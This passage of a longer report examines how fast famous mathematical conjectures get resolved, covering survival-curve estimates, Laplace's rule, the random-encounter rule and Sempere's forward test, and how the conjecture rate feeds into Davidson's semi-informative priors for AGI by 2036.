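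By default, LOGEST also fits the curve's starting height, so the curve need not begin at 100 per cent. If it begins at 90 per cent, for example, the fitted half-life is the time it takes to fall to 45 per cent, which is longer than the time it takes for half the original conjectures to be resolved. AI Impacts doesn't say on the page whether it forced the curve to start at 100 per cent.

Dividing resolutions by total years of waiting avoids both problems. It also makes a margin of error easy to calculate, which Bergal's page doesn't include. If the list had 60 resolutions, as the 2012 list did, the usual 95 per cent interval around 1 in 169 would run from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 220. That interval includes the 1 in 145 calculated from the older list and excludes 1 in 100.

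The close match between the curve and the exponential is weaker evidence for a constant resolution rate than it looks. Each point on a Kaplan-Meier curve is the previous point multiplied by a fraction, so chance errors carry forward and neighbouring points tend to lie on the same side of the true curve. This makes the line smooth even when there are few data, so it could easily hide a moderate rise or fall in the resolution rate as conjectures get older.

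### Which conjectures people remember

Bergal lists several ways the conjectures people remember may differ from conjectures in general, but doesn't say whether each one raises or lowers the rate.

She suggests that old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved them. If so, the list is missing some old open problems and the estimated rate is too high. In the invented list, forgetting the conjecture that has been open for 180 years would leave three resolutions in 220 years of exposure, raising the rate from 0.0075 to 0.0136.

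The opposite can also happen, because mathematicians often start calling a conjecture a theorem once it is proved, and someone searching for conjectures may then miss it. Gauss and Legendre conjectured in the 1790s how the prime numbers thin out, and Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896. It is now called the prime number theorem, and few people would put it on a list of conjectures. Goldbach's conjecture is still called a conjecture because it is still open, which is also much of the reason it is famous. If old solved cases like the prime number theorem are often missing, the estimated rate is too low.

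Recently solved conjectures are probably also easier to remember, which could bias the rate in either direction. If the list includes conjectures because they were recently proved but omits open problems of similar importance, it contains too many resolutions and the rate is too high. The rate is too low if the list covers recent solutions and open problems equally well but has too few resolutions because nineteenth-century solutions have been forgotten.

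Bergal adds that this bias matters only because the rate at which people pose conjectures has probably changed. The reasoning seems to be that if the rate were steady, recent solutions would show the same mix of short and long waits as earlier ones. That is correct for the waits of solved conjectures, but a Kaplan-Meier curve also depends on the ratio of solved to open conjectures, which selective memory can change even when the rate is steady.

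The clearest bias Bergal lists is that especially hard conjectures may be more notable. As with the 2012 list, this makes the estimated rate too low for conjectures in general. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes the AI Impacts conjectures as "not explicitly selected for difficulty", but choosing famous conjectures still favored hard ones to some extent.

Fame can lower the estimated rate even for the conjectures that belong on the list. Suppose a conjecture has a 1 in 100 chance of being solved each year, whatever its age, but becomes well known enough for the list only after 20 years without a solution. If the compiler counts those 20 years as exposure, the average wait comes out at 120 years instead of 100, and the estimated rate falls to 1 in 120. Counting from when the conjecture became notable corrects this, but that date is much harder to find than the date when someone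 proposed it.

The sizes of these biases are unknown, so they can't be added up. For a new, untested conjecture, the selection for difficulty probably outweighs the other biases, which would make 1 in 169 too low. For a problem that is already famous, the error could go in either direction, depending on whether the list is missing more old open problems or more old solved ones.

### No proofs in six years

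Sempere (2023) compiled a separate list of 206 open conjectures, to check later how many had been solved. In the comments on his post, a reader asked whether the AI Impacts data could be used for a test on past cases. The reply said that the data seemed to contain no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020, and called this odd.

It would be somewhat odd for no conjectures to be resolved between 2014 and 2020, even if the AI Impacts rate is right. Suppose the list had 84 open conjectures in 2014, as many as Hisano and Sornette found two years earlier. At a rate of 1 in 169 a year, mathematicians should have resolved about three of them by 2020, and the chance that they resolved none is about 5 per cent. At 1 in 100, the expected number is five and the chance of none is below 1 per cent.

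Mathematicians did prove several well-known conjectures in those years. In 2015 Terence Tao proved Paul Erdős's discrepancy conjecture, which had been open for more than 80 years. In 2019 Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, which had been open since 1992, and Dimitris Koukoulopoulos and James Maynard announced a proof of the Duffin-Schaeffer conjecture, which dated from 1941. Either the 2014 list didn't include conjectures like these or the 2020 update missed some of the proofs.

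A few missed proofs would not change the estimate much. Adding three resolutions to a list with 60 would raise the rate by 5 per cent, from 1 in 169 to about 1 in 161. The omissions matter more as a sign of how carefully the list was updated, because the compilers may also have missed older resolutions, and nobody knows how many.

Sempere proposed a better way to use past data, which was to check how many problems on Wikipedia's 2015 list of unsolved problems have since been solved. The list was made before anyone knew which problems would be solved, so the fame that comes with a proof could not have affected which were included. Sempere had not done this because checking every problem would take a lot of time. The method would still favour hard problems, but it would measure the rate at which already famous problems are solved, without requiring guesses about which old conjectures had been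 forgotten. AI Impacts' 2014 list could serve the same purpose if someone rechecked its open entries.

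## 2021: from a half-life to a first-trial probability for AGI

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published in March 2021 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), brought the AI Impacts figure into AGI forecasting. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how much work has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but hears nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign, in 2021, to AGI existing by the end of 2036.

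This kind of estimate leaves out more detailed evidence by design. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Coefficient Giving's summary of the work, describes it as a starting point, which a forecaster can then move up or down using that evidence.

### Laplace's rule and a starting chance of one half

In the simplest version of the model, each calendar year of AI research is a trial with the same chance p of producing AGI. Nobody knows p, so the forecaster spreads probability over its possible values. A year without AGI is less likely if p is high, so each such year shifts probability towards lower values.

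The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, asking how sure one can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, suggested starting with a uniform spread. Under it, p is as likely to lie between 0.90 and 0.91 as between 0 and 0.01. After n failures and no success, the chance of success at the next trial is then 1/(n + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule. This is the share of successes the forecaster would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials.

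Davidson counts 64 failed years up to the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. The chance of no AGI in any of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That is about 0.80, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson finds this far too high because the rule starts at a probability of 1/2 before any failures. The rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI even odds of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance of arriving within ten. These early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which the problem doesn't determine. The ten-year probability is 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials.

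After 64 failures, the forecast still depends heavily on the starting chance. If that chance is 1/300 instead of 1/2, the forecast for 2036 falls from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent.

### Replacing 1/2 with 1/N

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure and changes the starting chance. He calls it the first-trial probability: the chance, judged before anyone has done any research, that the first year of effort succeeds. If it is 1/N, the forecaster begins as if they had seen N trials with one success among them. After n real failures, the chance for the next year is

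1/(N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. With N = 100, the chance starts at 1 in 100 and falls to 1 in 200 after a century of failure. The smaller the starting chance, the less a given run of failures changes it, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from early failures.

The same cancellation as before gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years:

m/(N + n + m − 1).

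Before any research, when n = 0, the probability of success within m years is one half at m = N − 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/N means a median wait of N − 1 years. After 64 failures, the probability of success in the next 16 years is 16/(N + 79).

The forecaster also chooses the number of imaginary successes, which Davidson calls virtual successes, v. If the chance starts at 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n/v), so a higher v means that each failure lowers the chance less. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/600 is much too large and the drop to 1/105 too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. A high value would suit someone who was confident that AGI belonged in a particular reference class whose members were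 all about equally hard.

He finds that the forecast depends much more on N than on v or the starting year. The main task is therefore choosing N, and he uses mathematical conjectures to inform that choice.

### Four reference classes

Davidson uses four classes of past cases to limit the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
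| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific or engineering field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technological development that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that such a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
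| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Two of the classes supply only upper limits. Davidson assumes that history contains two transformative developments, and argues that AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. He uses the other class, technologies under development in 2020, to rule out absurd results. If ten potentially transformative technologies each had a high annual chance of success, the same method would predict many upheavals every decade, whereas Davidson expects fewer than one every twenty years.

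The top-ranked class is based on 11 achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. The supplement on that class, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, includes the development of molecular biology from 1927, when the structure of DNA was unknown, to 1957. It also includes the spread of steam engines from the first commercial model in 1712 to 1860, when they supplied 80 per cent of American power. The average completion time is 78 years, which at face value suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

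All 11 of those efforts succeeded, so the average has the same fault as Arbesman and Courtland's 18 solved problems, as Davidson acknowledges. He cuts his conservative estimate by a factor of 3 to allow for research efforts that failed and left no famous result. That factor alone lowers the bottom of the range from 1/100 to 1/300. It is a judgement, because there is no list of failed efforts from which to calculate it.

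AI Impacts did have such a list for conjectures, since its survival curve includes conjectures that are still open. Davidson calls this data better than the data for any other class, including the class he considers most relevant, which has a hand-picked sample of successes. He ranks conjectures as the least relevant class because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is similar to developing AGI.

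His preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He doesn't combine the four rows by formula to get these numbers. He considers all four arguments fairly weak, and writes that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of 3. Reviewers suggested other classes, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality or flying to the moon, which might have given quite different limits.

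### What 1 in 170 implies for 2036

Davidson publishes the chance of AGI by 2036 for several first-trial probabilities, but not for 1/170. The middle column below therefore gives values calculated from the formula 16/(N + 79), which agree with all the values he published.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, calculated | AGI by 2036, published |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
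| 1/170 | 6.4% | – |
| 1/200 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The conjecture figure alone would give a forecast of 6.4 per cent, about 1.5 times the 4.2 per cent from Davidson's central value. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI not existing at the end of 2020. The first-trial probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 1.8, but the forecasts differ by less because 64 failures lower the higher probability proportionally more.

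Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability was 1/300, or 0.33 per cent, which gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the model by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, mistakenly gives 4 per cent as the first-trial probability. That starting value would give a 15 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

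Uncertainty about how quickly conjectures are resolved changes the forecast only a little. Hisano and Sornette's annual rate of 1 in 100 gives 8.9 per cent, the top of Davidson's range for this version of the model. Bergal's rounded half-life of 100 years gives 7.2 per cent. If the AI Impacts list had 60 resolutions, the margin of error from chance alone runs from 1 in 130 to 1 in 220, which gives forecasts of 7.7 to 5.4 per cent.

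The choice of starting year has a similar effect. With a first-trial probability of 1/170, counting from 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, gives 6.2 per cent. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 7.8 per cent. The starting year matters because each counted year of failure is evidence that AGI is hard. It made no difference for P versus NP because that forecast assumed a known, constant rate, which failure doesn't change.

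### Matching the rate or matching the half-life

The AI Impacts half-life of 117 years and the annual rate of about 1 in 170 imply each other if the rate is constant. Davidson's model does not hold the rate constant, so a forecaster using it has to decide which of the two figures to keep.

Davidson keeps the annual rate from the conjecture data, about 1/170, as the first-trial probability for AGI. With one virtual success, this implies a median wait of 169 years, 52 years longer than the half-life in the data. The median is longer because the model treats the annual probability of success as uncertain. The average is 1/170, but the model also allows for much lower values, which lead to extremely long waits and make the mean wait infinite. The model gives an 18 per cent chance that AGI would still not exist after 750 years of research, whereas the fitted curve leaves only 1.2 per cent of conjectures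 open after that time.

Keeping the half-life of 117 years requires a first-trial probability of 1/118, which changes the forecast for 2036 to 8.1 per cent. One can also choose the probability to match the share of conjectures resolved by some other age on the fitted curve. The figures below are calculated from the half-life and Davidson's formula, except that the last row holds the rate fixed.

| What the forecaster takes from the conjecture data | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2021 | AGI by 2036 |
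|---|---|---|---|
| The annual rate | 1/170 | 1/234 | 6.4% |
| 26% resolved within 50 years | 1/146 | 1/210 | 7.1% |
| 45% resolved within 100 years | 1/125 | 1/189 | 7.8% |
| Half resolved within 117 years | 1/118 | 1/182 | 8.1% |
| A rate of exactly 1/170 that failures don't change | 1/170 | 1/170 | 9.0% |

Davidson sets the first-trial probability for the top-ranked class by matching the chance of success over a long period. He justifies 1/300 by noting that it gives AGI a 25 per cent chance within 100 years, which feels roughly right to him as a conservative view. If he had used the share of conjectures resolved within 100 years in the same way, his table would have shown about 1/125 for conjectures instead of 1/170. That would have put them slightly above the limit of 1/130 that he derives from transformative developments.

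The last row of the table uses the data most literally. At a constant rate, a conjecture stated in 1956 and still open at the end of 2020 would have a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in 2021 and a 9.0 per cent chance by the end of 2036. Davidson's formula gives only a 1 in 234 chance of AGI being developed in 2021, because it counts the 64 years without success as evidence that AGI is harder than the reference class suggested.

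The more weight the record of conjectures carries, the less those years should lower the estimate. A list with 60 resolutions at a rate of 1 in 170 covers about 10,200 conjecture-years, so adding 64 years of AI research without success would lower the rate only to 1 in 171. Davidson's term for this weight is 60 virtual successes, and it gives a forecast of 8.9 per cent. With one virtual success, the whole list counts as a single success in 170 years, so another 64 years without one lower the rate considerably. With half a virtual success, the bottom of his preferred range, the forecast falls to 5.0 per cent.

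Giving the list so little weight is reasonable for someone who doubts that AGI is much like a conjecture. Even if the average rate for conjectures is well established, AGI's own rate could be ten times lower. But the gap between 6.4 and 9.0 per cent then reflects doubt about the analogy, and the conjecture data don't determine its size. If the starting chance stays at 1/170, becoming less sure that it applies to AGI lowers the forecast, because the failures so far then count for more.

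Another possible reason to let failure lower the estimate is that conjectures may differ greatly in difficulty. The easy ones would then be solved early, and a problem still open after 64 years would probably be one of the harder ones. But 1/170 would then be an average over problems of all ages, so the chance in the first year must be higher. A forecaster who wants the rate to fall with age should start it above 1/170, because starting at the average and then lowering it counts the difficulty of old problems twice.

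### What the conjectures contributed

Davidson's central value of 1/300 is well below the conjecture figure and equal to his conservative estimate for ambitious technologies. It is also close to the middle of his range in proportional terms, at about three times the bottom value and a third of the top one. The same range and central value could be reached from the other three rows without the row on conjectures.

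A rough calculation shows that a low-ranked reference class could have changed the forecast only slightly. Suppose the other considerations pointed to 1/300 and conjectures received a tenth of the weight. The weighted average of the two first-trial probabilities would be about 1/279, and the forecast for 2036 would rise from 4.2 to 4.5 per cent. With a quarter of the weight, it would reach 4.8 per cent. These weights are illustrative, as Davidson doesn't assign any.

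The conjecture figure offers some reassurance about the order of magnitude. It comes from a different kind of record and was not adjusted by hand, yet it lies within the range of 1/1000 to 1/100. It also satisfies the upper limits of 1/100 and 1/130, though not the stricter limit of 1/300, and it fits Davidson's remark that he prefers the higher end of his range. A figure like 1/5 or 1/20,000 would have been a reason to recheck the other estimates.

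The reassurance is limited, because very few plausible results from the conjecture data would have fallen far enough outside Davidson's range to matter. His range spans a factor of ten, and he allows for an error of at least a factor of 3 in each estimate. For the estimate of 1/170, a factor of 3 in either direction gives starting chances from about 1/57 to 1/510, and forecasts from 12 to 2.7 per cent.

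### "Not explicitly selected for difficulty"

Davidson's description of the conjectures is literally true, but it omits the bias towards hard problems that Bergal warned about. This bias matters more for him than for AI Impacts, which was describing notable conjectures. He needs the chance, judged in advance, that a new effort succeeds in its first year, and the list is least informative about that. As a rate for new conjectures in general, 1/170 is probably too low, and a corrected forecast would be above 6.4 per cent.

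If every conjecture on the list had to stay open for 20 years to become famous, leaving those years out shortens the mean wait from 169 to 149 years and raises the forecast from 6.4 to 7.0 per cent. This calculation does not correct for the larger problem that famous conjectures may have been harder from the start, and no one knows how much that correction would add to the forecast.

A forecaster could still defend 1/170 by arguing that AGI was recognisably a very hard goal in 1956, so famous problems are the right comparison. But that argument relies on a list selected for difficulty, which fits poorly with Davidson's description. The argument also makes it harder to justify adjusting fully for 64 years of failure, because famous conjectures have usually resisted solution for a while too, and the rate of 1/170 already reflects this.

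In a discussion of the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one commenter objected that a first trial for AGI isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and called the approach "useless". A reply expressed some sympathy but argued that dropping the assumption of identical trials changes little, since the first-trial probability and the reference classes mostly determine the result. This addresses the later trials but doesn't settle what the first one means. Of the four reference classes, only conjectures usually have a dated statement of the goal as their starting point.

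Davidson counts a calendar year as a trial only if it had sustained AGI research. AI Impacts counted every year since a conjecture was stated, including years when nobody may have been working on it. This is another reason to think that 1/170 understates the chance of success per year of real effort.

### From 4 per cent to 8, and after 2021

The central value gives 4.2 per cent when trials measure time, but Davidson also considers trials that measure effort. In one version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI so far. In another, it is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so many such trials would fit into the years before 2036, and the central forecasts rise to 8 and 15 per cent respectively. His final forecast, which mixes the three versions and puts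 some weight on a later starting date and on AGI being impossible, is about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. That 8 per cent is close to the 8.1 per cent obtained from the conjectures' half-life only by coincidence.

All of these are forecasts from 2021. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failed years, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 10/(N + 79). That is 4.0 per cent for the conjecture figure and 2.6 per cent for Davidson's central value. In the calendar-year version, each year without AGI lowers the annual chance, however much AI systems improve. One weakness Davidson lists is that the approach omits evidence about how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it.

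His own view has not fallen in the same way. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, *How quickly AI could transform the world*, he said that AI capable of taking over control of society and the economy was "pretty likely to happen in the next 20 years". The remark doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, because it concerns a different event from AGI as he defined it in 2021 and draws on everything he knew about AI. He now works at the research organisation Forethought, whose page on him, *Tom Davidson*, lists a September 2026 article arguing that a shortage of data will slow an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capabilities, but won't prevent one.

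## 2019 to 2026: does a conjecture become less likely to fall as it ages?

Davidson's formula lowers the yearly chance of success with each year of failure, while the constant rate fitted to the AI Impacts list is the same at every age. If both start at 1 in 170, they barely differ for a conjecture stated last year. For one that has been open for 200 years, the formula gives a 1 in 370 chance of success in the next year, while the constant rate still gives 1 in 170.

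Lipton and Regan found a similar disagreement in December 2019, in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*. They compared Hisano and Sornette's constant rate of 1 per cent a year with a rule that uses only a problem's age.

### A problem met at a random moment

Suppose a conjecture will stay open for L years in total, and someone first hears of it at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in those L years. It is t years old at that moment. It will last at least s more years if L is at least t + s, which means that the moment falls within the first t/(t + s) of its life. The chance of that is

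t/(t + s).

With s = t/3 the chance is 75 per cent, and with s = 3t it is 25 per cent. The remaining wait therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being between a third of the present age and three times it. For 90 per cent confidence, the range is from a nineteenth of the present age to 19 times it.

Lipton and Regan took this rule from the Doomsday Argument, which applies it to humanity and treats a person's own birth as the random moment. If 50 billion people were born before you, the argument gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than a trillion people will ever live.

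They dated P versus NP from Gödel's 1956 letter, which made the problem 63 years old in 2019. The rule gives a 50 per cent chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208. With a constant 1 per cent chance a year, the corresponding range is about 2048 to 2158. The two forecasts are fairly similar because the problem's age was fairly close to the age at which the rules agree.

Lipton and Regan put that age at 87 years. The random-encounter rule gives an 87-year-old conjecture a 75 per cent chance of staying open for at least another 29 years, a third of its age. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance is 0.99²⁹, or 74.7 per cent. The two rules match at just below 86 years, and 87 is the next age divisible by three. For older conjectures, the random-encounter rule gives a better chance of staying open than the constant rate does, and the gap widens with age. Such conjectures would not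 be rare, since 42 per cent would reach 87 years at the constant rate.

| Age now | Random encounter: chance of resolution next year | Random encounter: still open in 50 years | Constant 1% a year: still open in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 17% | 61% |
| 50 | 1 in 51 | 50% | 61% |
| 87 | 1 in 88 | 64% | 61% |
| 200 | 1 in 201 | 80% | 61% |
| 284 | 1 in 285 | 85% | 61% |

The age at which the two estimates are equal depends on how far ahead one looks. For an 87-year-old conjecture, the random-encounter rule gives a slightly higher chance of resolution in the next year than 1 per cent. That yearly chance falls as the conjecture ages, so the total over 29 years is slightly lower than at a constant 1 per cent a year.

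Lipton and Regan also tried a rate of 2 per cent, which moves the crossing to 43 years and widens the conflict. But that figure describes growth in the number of conjectures, not the rate at which they are resolved. At the fitted 1 per cent, a century-old conjecture has a 61 per cent chance of lasting another 50 years, against 67 per cent under the random-encounter rule, a small difference for a method this rough. The results differ substantially only for much older problems. Goldbach's conjecture, now 284 years old, has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 284 years under the random-encounter rule and a 6 per cent chance at the fitted rate.

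Lipton and Regan concluded that something must undermine at least one of the two arguments. They noted that data supported the constant rate, whereas their own rule was quite generic.

### Who meets a conjecture at random?

Lipton and Regan stress that the rule applies only if a person learns of the problem at a random moment in its life, and their own experience shows how easily that condition fails. Regan learned of P versus NP in 1979, eight years after Cook's paper. If that had been a random moment, he should have been 75 per cent confident of a solution by 2003, and the problem would have had a 1 in 6 chance of lasting until 2019. Lipton heard of it within weeks or months of Cook's paper, and for him the same calculation gives about 1 in 1,000. Experts tend to hear of problems early. Someone who picks up the name from a blog decades later is closer to a random observer, and Lipton and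 Regan think the inference is stronger for such a person.

Even with truly random encounters, the two rules need not conflict. If people state conjectures at a steady pace and each has a 1 per cent chance of resolution every year, whatever its age, then an open conjecture picked at random has exactly a 75 per cent chance of lasting at least another third of its present age, as the random-encounter rule predicts. But this is an average over all ages. The chance is 94 per cent for a 20-year-old conjecture, which needs to last about 7 more years, and 51 per cent for a 200-year-old one, which needs to last about 67.

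The 75 per cent is thus a reasonable answer for someone who doesn't know how long conjectures usually last, but anyone who knows the rate can do better by using it and ignoring the conjecture's age.

Growth in mathematics also changes the average, because a problem picked at random from those open today is more likely to be early in its life than late. If the number of new conjectures rises by 2 per cent a year, as Hisano and Sornette estimated, most open conjectures are young and will stay open for longer than they already have. The share that stay open for at least another third of their present age rises from 75 per cent without growth to 90 per cent.

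### Easy problems leave the pool first

So far we have assumed that every conjecture has the same rate of being solved. If some are easier than others, a conjecture's age becomes informative even though its own chance of being solved never changes.

Suppose there are 100 easy conjectures, each resolved at a rate of 0.03 a year, and 100 hard ones, each resolved at a rate of 0.003. Nobody can tell them apart in advance.

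| Age | Easy ones still open | Hard ones still open | Average annual rate among those open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 61 |
| 50 | 22 | 86 | 1 in 117 |
| 100 | 5 | 74 | 1 in 213 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 55 | 1 in 320 |

Mathematicians solve most easy conjectures within 50 years, so a conjecture that is still open after a century is almost certainly hard. Hard conjectures have a solution rate of 0.003 from the start, but a forecaster who knows only a conjecture's age should still lower the estimated chance of a solution from 1 in 61 to 1 in 213.

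A wide enough spread of rates leads to the random-encounter formula. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, consider an event that has a constant but unknown rate and has not happened in t years. They put the chance that it doesn't happen in the next s years at 1/(1 + s/t), or t/(t + s).

One way to derive this is to start by treating every rate λ as equally likely. A problem with rate λ stays open for t years with probability exp(−λt), so after t years the relative weight on λ is t·exp(−λt). Averaging its chance of lasting another s years over those weights gives

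∫ t·exp(−λt)·exp(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s),

where the integral runs over all positive rates. Nobody needs to have met the conjecture at a random moment. It is enough that the forecaster has no idea what the rate is.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that this rule works poorly when there is reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. A young conjecture that experts already consider hard meets both conditions. The formula gives a one-year-old conjecture a 50 per cent chance of resolution within the next year, because the equal weighting includes rates of several resolutions a year, which one year without a resolution hardly rules out.

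Davidson's formula can produce both of the rules that Lipton and Regan compared, as well as rules between them, if the age of a conjecture, t, replaces the years of failed research. The chance that the conjecture falls in the next year is then 1/(N + t/v), where v is the number of virtual successes. This is the random-encounter rule when N = 1 and v = 1, and the chance stays at 1/N when v is very large. When the formula is applied to a list of conjectures, v measures how similar their rates are.

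### What the old lists can rule out

Under the random-encounter rule, 50 per cent of the conjectures that reach the age of 20 should be resolved before they are 40, and 80 per cent before they are 100. On the curve Bergal describes, which has a half-life of 117 years, the shares are 11 and 38 per cent. The list would have to be missing a very large number of entries to close that gap. In its pure form, then, the rule describes famous conjectures poorly in their first century.

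A milder decline in the rate could easily have escaped notice. Suppose half of all conjectures are resolved at a rate of 0.012 a year and half at 0.004. The average rate among those still open falls by about two fifths over three centuries, from 1 in 125 a year at the start to 1 in 154 after one century and 1 in 214 after three. Yet the survival curve for this mixture stays within about 4 percentage points of a plain exponential with a rate of 0.0065 for all 300 years. With 144 conjectures, the number on Hisano and Sornette's list, chance alone produces errors of that size in the middle of the curve, so a good exponential fit doesn't rule out such a decline.

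Over the first 64 years, Davidson's figure for the age of AI research, this mixture lowers the annual chance by about 13 per cent. His formula with N = 170 and v = 1 lowers it by 27 per cent. Such a mild difference in difficulty would justify about half of his reduction, and the rest would have to come from doubt about whether AGI resembles a conjecture.

Each conjecture's chance of being resolved in a given year may rise as the number of mathematicians grows and their methods improve. Meanwhile, the easier conjectures tend to be resolved first, which lowers the average chance among those still open. These two effects could roughly cancel, and the survival curve would then look exponential even though neither assumption behind it was true.

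The very old cases fit a falling rate better than a constant one. At a constant 1 per cent a year, a century-old conjecture has an 8 per cent chance of reaching the age of 358 years, as Fermat's Last Theorem did, and a chance of about 1 in 250 million of reaching the age of the honeycomb conjecture. Under the random-encounter rule, the chances are 28 and 5 per cent. But these cases are weak evidence, because there are only a handful and people remember them for having taken so long.

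Other clues may also indicate a conjecture's difficulty better than its age does. Lipton and Regan ask whether a conjecture takes longer to resolve when experts disagree about the answer. The computer scientist Ryan Williams, for instance, put the probability that P and NP are different at 80 per cent, but gave even odds on a related question about two much smaller classes of problems. Too few such estimates exist to test the idea. One of Lipton and Regan's readers suggested that the chance of a solution rises sharply when a new mathematical tool arrives, then declines. If so, the time since the last relevant tool arrived would matter more than the conjecture's age.

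### Sempere's 206 open conjectures

All this evidence comes from lists that people compiled after many of the results were known. A forward test avoids that problem. Nuño Sempere set one up for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a forecasting research group, and described it in January 2023 in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*. Sempere took 206 open conjectures and used Laplace's rule to predict how many would be resolved within 3, 5 and 10 years.

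He started from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022. He skipped problems without a full page or a substantial section of their own, because their dates would have been hard to find and their resolution hard to track. He also left out combinatorial games and many conjectures about primes, whose entries were mostly too short. Where several problems were equivalent, he kept the oldest formulation, and he approximated some of the dates. Any conjecture found to have been solved before November 2022 was to be dropped, not counted as a success.

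A week after the date of that list, Sempere deposited the data with the Internet Archive in *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022). The deposit also includes reasons for rejecting some entries and probabilities of resolution by 2027 and 2032.

Laplace's rule counts each year a conjecture has stayed open as a failed trial. A conjecture that has been open for n years has an m/(n + m + 1) chance of being resolved within the next m years. For a three-year period, that chance is 12.5 per cent for a 20-year-old conjecture and 1.5 per cent for a 200-year-old one. Sempere's program drew a random outcome for each conjecture, counted the resolutions, and repeated this 10,000 times.

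The table gives Sempere's 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The averages in that column follow from check totals in his code. The two constant-rate columns were calculated for this report as a comparison. At rate r, the expected number of resolutions in m years is 206 × (1 − exp(−rm)).

| Window | Laplace's rule | Constant 1 in 169 | Constant 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, to November 2025 | 10.7 (6 to 16) | 3.6 (1 to 7) | 6.1 (2 to 10) |
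| 5 years, to November 2027 | 17.2 (11 to 24) | 6.0 (2 to 10) | 10.0 (5 to 15) |
| 10 years, to November 2032 | 31.2 (23 to 40) | 11.8 (7 to 18) | 19.6 (13 to 27) |

Laplace's rule predicts about three times as many resolutions as the AI Impacts rate, so the test can distinguish between them. Three or fewer resolutions in the first three years would fall outside even Sempere's 98 per cent interval, which runs from 4 to 18. A count of 12 would be very surprising if the rate were 1 in 169. A three-year count between 6 and 10 would be compatible with both Laplace's rule and a constant rate of 1 in 100. The longer windows separate those two better, but their predictions still overlap somewhat after ten years.

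Laplace's rule predicts the most resolutions, even though its rate falls as a conjecture ages, because it starts from a chance of one half. It therefore still gives young conjectures a very high chance of resolution after a few decades of failure. Over the first three years, its average for the whole list is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1 in 56.

This limits what the total can show about ageing. A constant rate of 1 in 56 would produce about 10.7, 17.6 and 33.6 resolutions in the three windows, almost the same as Laplace's rule. Testing whether older conjectures are less likely to be resolved would require looking at the ages of the ones that were resolved. Under Laplace's rule, a 20-year-old conjecture is more than eight times as likely as a 200-year-old one to be resolved within three years, while under any constant rate the two are equally likely. With so few resolutions, the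 comparison would be rough.

If the count fell outside a 99 per cent interval, Sempere planned to become more sceptical of using Laplace's rule in arbitrary fields. He would then try to adjust the rule, for instance by adding imaginary failures so that its first estimate is no longer one half. He could choose the number of failures to match the three-year result, then check whether the adjusted rule predicted the five- and ten-year results. Adding failures is similar to Davidson's replacement of 1/2 with 1/N, and Sempere said he would like to see the same experiment with Davidson's method. With N = 170, that method predicts fewer than 3.6 resolutions in the first three years.

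### No published count

The three-year window closed in November 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published a result. As of mid-October 2026, neither *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* nor the comments on the post included one, and nobody else seems to have published a count.

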